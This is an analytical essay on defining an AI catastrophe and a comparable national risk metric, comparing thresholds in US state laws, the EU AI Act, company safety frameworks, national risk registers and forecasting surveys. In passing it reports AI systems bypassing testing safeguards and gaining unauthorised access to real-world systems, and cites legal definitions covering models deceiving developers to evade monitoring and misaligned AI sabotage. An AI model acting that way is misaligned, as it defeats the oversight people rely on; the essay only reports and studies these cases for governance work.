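# Defining the catastrophic event and the risk metric for comparing frontier AI risk between states

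## What a national estimate of AI catastrophe risk has to state

A national estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a figure or rating that a state publishes for the danger of a catastrophe involving frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since 2024, groups of governments have been trying to agree on common thresholds for this danger and on ways to make their test results comparable.

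Suppose two governments each estimate their AI catastrophe risk at 1%. One may mean the chance that a single model causes ten deaths this year, and the other the chance that all AI activity in the country leads to a million deaths by 2050. Nobody can tell which country is in greater danger until both governments state the event, source and period their estimates cover.

In safety work, risk means the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from an international safety guide, and it matches the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier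 AI Risk Management*, 2026). A ministry using that standard might count the benefits of AI against the harms and report a smaller figure, so an estimate of catastrophe risk should leave the benefits out.

On this definition, "1%" does not fully state a risk, because it gives a likelihood but no severity. Severity can be a number of deaths or injuries, an amount of money, or an event that might lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of such an intermediate event is usually easier to estimate, but that it is harder to decide what likelihood is acceptable. A state that reports the chance of acquisition should normally get a higher figure than one that reports the chance of mass deaths from the same weapon, since many acquired weapons would never kill anyone.

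### A sentence with blanks

A complete estimate is a sentence in which the government has filled every blank:

A national estimate of AI catastrophe risk has to state the chance that [an event of this size], [caused in this way] [by these models] and [harming people here], occurs [per this unit] [within this time], [given these safeguards].

One way to fill it would be:

> There is a 1% chance that AI activity in the country will cause an event during 2027 that kills at least 1,000 people inside our borders. This counts events that involve any frontier model and happen through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. The estimate covers all AI activity in the country and assumes the safeguards in force on 1 January.

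The chance can only rise or stay the same if the threshold drops from 1,000 deaths to ten, the end date moves from 2027 to 2050, or deaths abroad also count. It can only fall or stay the same if the estimate covers one named model instead of all AI activity in the country.

The severity threshold is the minimum number of deaths or injuries, or the minimum amount of loss, for an event to count as a catastrophe. The counting rules specify which causes, models and places the estimate covers. For example, they determine whether it includes a cyberattack that a foreign group plans with a domestic model. The time window is the period in which the event must occur.

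An estimate has to state its unit of exposure, meaning what the risk is counted per. This is easy to overlook, but two limits from older industries show why it matters. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear regulator, which calls the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. If the units are ignored, the aviation limit looks 100,000 times stricter. But a year has 8,760 hours, so the nuclear limit is roughly 1.1 in 100 million per plant-hour, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about eleven. Even that comparison means little, because the aviation rule concerns the possible loss of a whole aircraft and the nuclear limit concerns a single death.

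The phrase about safeguards distinguishes what risk managers call inherent risk, the risk before any protective measures, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. A state could truthfully report a high inherent risk and a low residual risk for the same models at the same time.

An estimate also has to state whether it gives the total risk or the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers increasingly report marginal risk, but they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If the baseline rises with each release, every new model can add little risk while the total keeps growing. States that report marginal risk therefore need to name their baselines, and a state also needs the total to know how much danger it is in.

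Most statements about AI risk omit several necessary details. Koessler and colleagues, for instance, imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with instructions from the company's AI system. Their example, meant only as an illustration, includes the cause and the model but not the period, the place or the number of deaths. The increase is also ambiguous. If the risk was 1% before, an increase of 0.01 percentage points makes it 1.01%, but an increase of 0.01% of the existing risk makes it 1.0001%.

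### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. The British nuclear limit is one example. The regulator also sets a lower threshold of one in a million per plant-year, below which it regards the risk as "broadly acceptable". Many industries use two thresholds like this and require operators whose risk falls between them to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

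A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted such thresholds by 2024, and Ziosi and colleagues report that they remain the most common criterion for frontier AI. They are practical because a developer can test what a model can do far more easily than it can estimate how many people will die as a result.

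Capability is the wrong quantity for comparing states, because harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. The same model, past the same capability threshold, can therefore pose quite different risks in two countries. Capability thresholds are also hard to compare with one another. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company may unwittingly set its autonomy threshold at one level of risk and its persuasion threshold at another. Risk estimates, by contrast, can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Comparing states therefore requires an estimate in the units of a risk threshold. Where to set the limit is a political choice, and two states can choose different limits while measuring risk in the same way.

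Developers and researchers use these labels inconsistently. In 2023 OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" for capability thresholds, by the definitions above. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) included adequate safeguards in their definition of a capability threshold and cautioned that others use the term for capabilities alone.

There is a serious case against relying on risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues themselves call them highly unreliable and advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, using risk thresholds to help set them. They add that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and governments presumably have the same reason. The 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 had similar worries. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2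 (strongly agree), their average agreement was 1.44 with the concern that companies may downplay risks and 1.23 with the concern that reliable methods for estimating risks are lacking. They favoured international harmonisation of thresholds (1.14) more than numerical or semi-numerical thresholds (0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed with the latter.

These objections apply mostly to using a risk estimate to decide whether a company may release a model. Comparing countries is a less demanding use. If an estimate states its units, analysts can give it a range, challenge it and correct it even when it is off by a factor of ten, whereas a capability level doesn't include a number of deaths that they could correct.

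### The exceedance curve

A single severity threshold discards much of what a government may know, because it treats an event with 1,000 deaths the same as one with a million. An exceedance curve keeps that distinction by giving, for each level of harm, the yearly frequency of events at least that bad. When the harm is deaths, engineers call it an F-N curve and plot the frequency, F, against the number of deaths, N. Regulators in other industries often set their limits for deaths in a similar form, as several pairs of likelihood and severity.

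The numbers below are invented.

| Deaths, at least | Country A: events per year | Country B: events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

Each row includes all the rows below it, so the frequencies can never increase down the table. Country A's expected frequency of events with at least 100 but fewer than 1,000 deaths is therefore 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008 a year, or once in 125 years. At values this small, the expected number of events per year is almost the same as the chance of at least one in the year. For example, if events occur independently at a steady rate of 0.01 a year, that chance is 0.995%.

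If country A sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths and country B sets it at ten, both will report a risk of 1% a year. With a threshold of 100 deaths for both, A's risk is twice B's. With a threshold of 10,000, B's risk is four times A's. The two governments can therefore agree on every other definition and still disagree about which country is more dangerous, only because they chose different thresholds.

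### Why governments have begun to need comparable figures

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union acknowledged a role in identifying common thresholds at which the risks of frontier models "would be severe without appropriate mitigations" (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They named meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks.

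The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), overstated the ministers' statement by describing it as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers did not define "severe" by a number of deaths, a likelihood or a period, and they left room for thresholds based on capabilities. Their phrase "without appropriate mitigations" also suggests they meant inherent risk, before mitigations, whereas a citizen asking how safe the country is wants to know the residual risk, after mitigations. China took part in the summit but is not among the signatories.

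Before the French summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, tried to turn the Seoul plan into steps. Its *AI risk thresholds* recommended that governments start with qualitative thresholds based on computing power and dangerous capabilities, refine them into numbers where possible, and agree on a glossary. Its suggested glossary terms included "alignment", "control" and "containment", but not "catastrophe". In August 2025, more than a year after Seoul, Schuett and colleagues still wrote that it was unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

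Diplomacy intensified in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", so the proposed trigger is again a capability. Two days later, at a high-level UN Security Council meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,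 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

The United States took a separate approach. By mid-October, the White House and leading AI companies had released a voluntary commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

The firmest promise of comparability is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format "to ensure comparability". France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom were among the signatories, but the United States and China did not sign. A standard format will help, but evaluations mostly measure what a model can do, so two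 governments could publish identical test scores and still expect very different numbers of deaths.

The Seoul statement, the September call and the Paris declaration contain no numerical estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and none of them commits a government to producing one. States have yet to present such estimates together for comparison. The methods for producing them are also new. Ziosi and colleagues found little research that gives explicit risk estimates for frontier AI, but they describe an approach by Murray and colleagues that a government could adapt. Analysts pick representative scenarios, break each into a chain of steps, estimate how likely and how harmful the chain would be without AI, use test results to judge how much AI changes each step, and combine the parts into an overall estimate. Barrett and colleagues have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk,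 where records of past attacks exist. Loss of control over AI systems has no comparable history, so a national estimate of that risk would have to rest largely on expert judgement.

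## How laws, companies and surveys define an AI catastrophe today

A government that needs a severity threshold can borrow one from an existing law, company policy, risk register or survey, but their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten million. Three American states set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A forecasting tournament set it at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

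The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a different definition. The European Union regulates "systemic risk" through its AI Act and a Code of Practice that helps companies comply with it. China grades workplace accidents by deaths, injuries and losses, whether or not AI was involved.

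OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* for its own safety decisions and its *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are equivalents of the *Preparedness Framework*. The British, Dutch and Swiss governments keep national risk registers, which rate many kinds of emergency on common scales. The two surveys are the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and a 2023 poll of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

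| Source | Harm counted | Threshold | Single event or total | Time window | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Deaths plus serious injuries; property | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Single incident | None | One developer's activity with a frontier model |
| RAISE Act as passed, New York | Deaths plus serious injuries; money or property | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Not specified | None | One large developer's activity with a frontier model |
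| RAISE Act as amended; SB 315, Illinois | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Single incident | None | As in SB 53 |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | "Mass casualties"; damage | No number of people; $500 million | Can combine a series of cyberattacks | None | One covered model |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Health, safety, security, rights, society | None | Not specified | None | One general-purpose model |
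| China, top accident grade | Deaths; serious injuries; direct losses | 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan | Single accident | None | One accident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deaths plus grave injuries; economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | None | One model |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deaths; property | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Single incident | None | One model |
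| Anthropic | Existential threats; global destabilisation | None | Not specified | None | The company's models and activities |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm" | None | Not specified | None | One model |
| UK risk register, top band | Deaths | More than 1,000 | One scenario | Two or five years | One scenario, nationally |
| Dutch risk register, top band | Deaths | More than 10,000 | One scenario | Five years | One scenario, nationally |
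| Swiss risk register, top band | Deaths | More than 10,000 | One scenario | None; gives a frequency | One scenario, nationally |
| Persuasion Tournament | Deaths | More than 10% of humanity | Total within five years | To 2030, 2050 or 2100 | All AI, worldwide |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | The human species | Final outcome | None, or 100 years | All AI, worldwide |

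The laws and company policies have no time window because they describe harm bad enough to justify precautions, which does not require a date. The registers and surveys estimate likelihoods, which mean little without a period or a frequency.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The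 act also lists several exclusions. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets it. On the natural reading, so does one that kills 30 and seriously injures 21. An attack that kills 50 people and injures no one else falls short, unless property losses exceed $1 billion.

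SB 53 gives no probability or time window for a "material" risk, so a 1% chance this year and a 1% chance by 2050 could both qualify, or neither could. A national estimate can use the act's severity threshold, but the government has to choose the time window. It also has to add up the risks from several developers, because the act's definition concerns what one developer does with a frontier model.

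The act also defines a "critical safety incident", which need not be a catastrophe. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, but also a loss of control over a frontier model that injures even one person. It also covers some cases with no victims, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report these incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly anonymised report on those it has reviewed, but treating them all as catastrophes would greatly overstate the number of catastrophes.

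The bill's casualty threshold was originally higher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that required death or serious injury to more than 100 people and allowed the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By the committee's 11 September analysis, legislators had lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and required the harm to arise from a single incident.

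Halving the number of people brings in smaller attacks, while the single-incident rule can exclude a series of them. Suppose a model with no human oversight carries out ten cyberattacks in one campaign, each causing $150 million in property losses. Under the July wording, the losses could be counted together as $1.5 billion, which is above the threshold. Under the wording that became law, a developer could argue that there were ten incidents, each far below the threshold. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. The list omits the lower number of people, presumably because that change widened the bill.

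Legislators give no reason for the number 50 in the act's sixteen opening paragraphs, which set out their findings and intent. California is also unlikely to revisit the number soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but that review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

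### The whistleblower section covers more models

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The second definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, applies to the rules that protect employees who report dangers. Both definitions use the same thresholds, but the second requires only a "foundation model", while the main definition requires a "frontier model".

A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both sections apply only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so the difference concerns these companies' smaller models. The law could protect an employee who reports that such a smaller model might help someone kill 60 people, although the same danger would not be a "catastrophic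 risk" in the company's published safety framework.

Legislators may not have intended the whistleblower definition to differ from the main one. The September committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the computing limit among the ways they had narrowed the bill, but the whistleblower definition does not have that exclusion. The whistleblower section also defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works) even if the only result is property loss, while the main section requires a death or bodily injury. A government that wants to adopt "the SB 53 definition" therefore has to choose between the two.

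### New York, Illinois and the vetoed bill

The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The harm counted only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a serious crime that the model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The definition had no single-incident rule, which left open whether the victims of several attacks could be counted together.

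Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that replaced this definition. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, AI policy analyst Justine Gluck calls the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk identical. AGORA's entry gives the signing date as the date of enactment but still has the older text, with a threshold of 100 people instead of 50.

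The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). A bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same thresholds and single-incident rule as SB 53, in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

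Illinois legislators also had two other bills before them. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The other bill used the term "critical risk" and set the threshold at more than 100 people. It also required that the developer's activity "result in" the harm, which sounds stricter than California's requirement that it "materially contribute" to the harm. California's July draft and New York's original act also had thresholds of about 100. Fifty became the common threshold after California adopted it and two other states followed.

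SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined "critical harm" without giving a number of deaths. The term covered "mass casualties" from certain weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. Damage of at least $500 million from such cyberattacks or crimes also qualified, as did other grave harms of comparable severity. The damage threshold was half of SB 53's, but an analyst would have to guess how many casualties count as "mass".

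### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a model that undermined elections without injuring anyone could meet it.

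The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code does not set a common death threshold for any of the four.

The AI Act's separate term, "serious incident", has a much lower threshold. One death, or serious harm to one person's health, is enough. If a European government counted serious incidents and an American state counted catastrophic ones, the European figure would be far higher even if both had the same technology and safeguards.

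China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers dangers such as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it sets no number of deaths for a catastrophe. China does set numerical thresholds for workplace accidents. Under the State Council's 2007 rules, the most serious of four grades covers accidents that cause at least 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan in direct losses.

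Those rules count deaths and injuries separately, so neither system is stricter in every case. An accident that kills 35 people and injures no one reaches China's top grade but not SB 53's threshold. One that seriously injures 60 people and kills no one has a large enough toll for SB 53 but reaches only China's second grade. The money thresholds are much further apart. China's 100 million yuan is about $14 million at seven yuan to the dollar, roughly a seventieth of California's $1 billion.

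The Chinese grades determine how officials report and investigate an accident, and were not written with frontier AI in mind. A Chinese estimate might still use them because officials already know them, but it would then include many events too small for an American estimate.

### Company policies

OpenAI defines "severe harm" in a footnote to the second version of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

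OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company uses to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code, uses "severe harm" differently. Its example is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. Even if "thousands" in the first document means only 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $100 billion, that document's thresholds are about 20 times higher for people and 100 times higher for money. OpenAI warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A government that collects company estimates needs to know which framework each figure comes from.

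The second framework, OpenAI's, also does not treat 50 deaths as a minimum. Its definition of systemic risk "includes" incidents of that size, but it also lists harmful manipulation, which may cause no deaths. This is because OpenAI uses one document for both the Californian law, which sets a number, and the European law, which does not.

The higher thresholds may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the framework no longer suited its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still using the existing framework on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is based on capability, not an estimate of deaths.

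In the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, rather than defining it numerically. Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company declines to adopt a statutory definition and says it handles laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. It published one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements.

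Anthropic's policy contains one rough yardstick. Its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers those that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 300,000 times SB 53's threshold. The comparison is loose because COVID-19 also had economic and social consequences, and Anthropic does not say how to weigh them. The yardstick also applies only to these weapons and does not define a catastrophe for the policy as a whole.

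Anthropic uses a different threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning those that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. The threshold is sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Such sabotage could happen this year without killing anyone, and the catastrophe could follow in ten years or never. The estimated chance of such sabotage would therefore be higher than the estimated chance of sabotage that eventually leads to mass deaths.

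The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives no number of deaths or dollars either. It identifies capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of "severe harm". If DeepMind and Anthropic each reported that a catastrophe is unlikely, a reader could not tell whether they meant events of the same size.

### National risk registers

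Governments already compare floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on common scales of impact and likelihood. In the UK's National Risk Register, officials call the highest overall level of impact "catastrophic". The overall level takes account of deaths, injuries, economic costs and other effects, and the top band for deaths starts above 1,000. Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, over the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for accidents and natural hazards.

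Officials usually assess the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five. If they applied this method to AI, they would use two years for a terrorist using a model to make a weapon, and five for a model escaping its developer's control by accident. They would then have to convert the two likelihoods to the same period before adding them.

The Dutch national risk assessment of 2022 sets its top band at more than 10,000 deaths, and analysts judge how likely each scenario is within five years. Switzerland's national risk analysis of 2020 has the same top band but uses eight classes, while the Dutch and British registers use five. Swiss analysts express likelihood as a frequency, such as once in 300 years. They rate deliberate attacks by plausibility instead, because they consider the frequency of such events too hard to estimate. Their method could therefore give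 a yearly rate for an AI accident but not for an AI-assisted attack.

An AI-assisted attack that killed 3,000 people would fall in the highest British band, the second-highest Dutch band and the third-highest Swiss band. An attack that killed 60 would meet SB 53's casualty threshold but reach only the middle British band, which covers 41 to 200 deaths. If each state counted only events in the top band of its own register, the British figure would include many events that the Dutch and Swiss figures left out.

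Registers also differ from the laws in that each rating covers one chosen scenario, whereas SB 53's threshold covers every incident above a minimum size. A low likelihood for one scenario does not mean that the combined likelihood of all other scenarios is low.

### Forecasting surveys

The most widely cited estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from surveys, which ask about far larger events than the laws cover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance of several kinds of disaster by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

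The answers depended heavily on the choice of event, even among the same people. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The superforecasters, so called because of their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, gave medians of 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' median was thus four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was more than five times as high.

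In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Other participants were asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%, although narrowing the cause should logically make the outcome less likely. A third version of the question covered only the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

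Disempowerment has no fixed death toll. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while almost everyone survived, and a state that counted only deaths would miss this. An attack that killed 100 million people would not count as extinction, would probably not count as permanent disempowerment, and would fall below the tournament's 10% threshold. So neither survey's catastrophe figure can be used as a government's estimate of the risk of events that kill 50, 1,000 or even a million people.

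### How summaries change a definition

Analysts often take definitions from summaries, and several summaries of SB 53 leave out serious injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined catastrophic risks in the synopsis of its July analysis as those causing "more than 100 deaths" or $1 billion in damage, and in its September synopsis it wrote "more than 50 deaths". Both analyses give the correct definition, which includes serious injuries, a few pages later. OpenAI also leaves out injuries in its compliance framework ("greater than 50 fatalities"), although it refers readers to the legal definition. Gluck includes serious injuries in one column of her chart but shortens the wording to "50+ deaths" in the next. Both columns also use "50+", which includes exactly 50 people, while the law requires more than 50.

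Leaving out serious injuries makes little difference for a pandemic that kills millions, but it matters much more for a chemical attack or a power failure, where the seriously injured may far outnumber the dead. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet SB 53's threshold more than four times over, but it would not count as a catastrophe under the shortened version.

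Suppose a state expects 0.01 events a year that kill more than 50 people, and another 0.02 a year that kill 50 or fewer but leave more than 50 dead or seriously injured. Two officials could both say in good faith that they had used California's threshold, yet the one working from the statute would report a risk of about 3% a year and the one working from the committee's synopsis would report 1%.

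Summaries can also make a definition broader. ASIS International's *New York's RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* described the New York bill as covering "death or injury to 100 or more people", leaving out the word "serious" before "injury". Under that wording, a cyberattack that made a train brake suddenly and bruised 100 passengers would count as much as one that killed them.

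## Setting the threshold in deaths, injuries and money

To set a severity threshold, a government has to decide which harms to count, whether to measure them relative to the size of the country, and how high the threshold should be. These choices can change a risk estimate more than most disagreements about AI do. A state that raises its threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 might report a risk five or 66 times lower, depending on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

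### Which deaths and injuries count

Deaths are the easiest harm to compare, because officials in most countries record them and define them in roughly the same way. Serious injuries are harder to compare. California's SB 53 gives them the same weight as deaths, but the definitions listed in AGORA's copy of the act don't include "serious injury", so two analysts could disagree about whether a broken arm counts.

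Injury figures are also rough. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, applies no test of severity to injuries. According to EM-DAT's *Impact Variables*, staff record people as injured when a source uses that word or a related one, such as "hospitalized". If a source mentions only "hundreds of injured", they enter 200, though they think this is probably too low.

Counting only deaths is simpler, but it would exclude a gas attack that blinds 500 people and kills nobody. A compromise is to count each injury as a fraction of a death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a "serious" injury at about a tenth of preventing a death. At that weight, the chemical attack from the previous section, which killed 20 people and seriously injured 200, would count as about 40 deaths and fall short of a threshold of 50. Since few states will agree on the weights, it is probably better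 to base the main estimate on deaths and publish a second one that includes serious injuries.

States also have to agree on how to count indirect deaths. The estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 includes deaths from the pandemic's effects on health systems and society, according to PreventionWeb, the UN disaster-risk office's website. Governments had reported only about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years. War researchers face the same problem and often count only battle deaths. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) accept that this understates a war's toll by omitting civilian and indirect deaths, but military deaths tend to be counted more reliably.

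The indicators in the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030, count only people who are missing or who die during a disaster or directly after it, as a direct result. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a power grid in January. Thirty people die in the first two days, in hospitals and road accidents, and another 400 die over the winter from cold and postponed treatment. The attack would fall below a threshold of 50 deaths under the Sendai rule but far exceed it if all excess deaths were counted.

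The cut-off date for counting deaths matters mainly for events that end up close to the severity threshold, such as a chemical release that kills 40 people at once and 20 more over the following year. International road statistics usually include deaths within 30 days of a crash, and that limit would miss most of the deaths in a pandemic. But a threshold only requires the toll to reach a certain number, and a severe pandemic would pass 1,000 deaths long before any sensible cut-off.

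### An absolute number or a share of the population

A thousand deaths in a state of 5 million people is one person in 5,000. In a state of 1.4 billion it is one in 1.4 million. An event would have to kill 280,000 people in the larger state to reach one in 5,000.

Setting the threshold as a share has some appeal because small countries have fewer hospitals, rescue workers and reserves. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity, which suggests a relative measure, but the database's tests for inclusion are mostly absolute. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* require at least ten deaths, at least 100 people affected, or an emergency declaration or call for international assistance. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* criticises these tests because they would exclude a lightning strike that kills nine people in a village of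 90, if the village copes with help from nearby.

However, a threshold set as a share of population produces odd results when used to compare states. At one death per 5,000 people, a state of 1.4 billion could lose 200,000 people in an AI-assisted attack and report no catastrophe. At one per 1.4 million, a state of 5 million would report a catastrophe after four deaths. The result also depends on borders, because the same attack on the same city could be a catastrophe if the city belonged to a small state but not a large one.

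A rule could combine an absolute number with a share of the population by setting the threshold at 1,000 deaths or one death per 20,000 people, whichever is lower. A state of 5 million would have a threshold of 250 deaths, and every state with more than 20 million people would have a threshold of 1,000. The EU uses a rule of this kind to decide which countries receive disaster aid, where it makes sense to treat small countries more generously. The rule is less suitable for comparing danger, because two states could follow it exactly and still estimate the chance of different events. An absolute number avoids this problem, and anyone who wants the share can divide by the population.

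### A low threshold or a high one

With a low threshold, events happen often enough to check the estimate against them. The record of terrorism shows how quickly such events become rare as the threshold rises. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. In the last ten years, about 8% of attacks killed at least ten people. In all 40 years, only one attack killed more than 1,000, the one on New York on 11 September 2001. The next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

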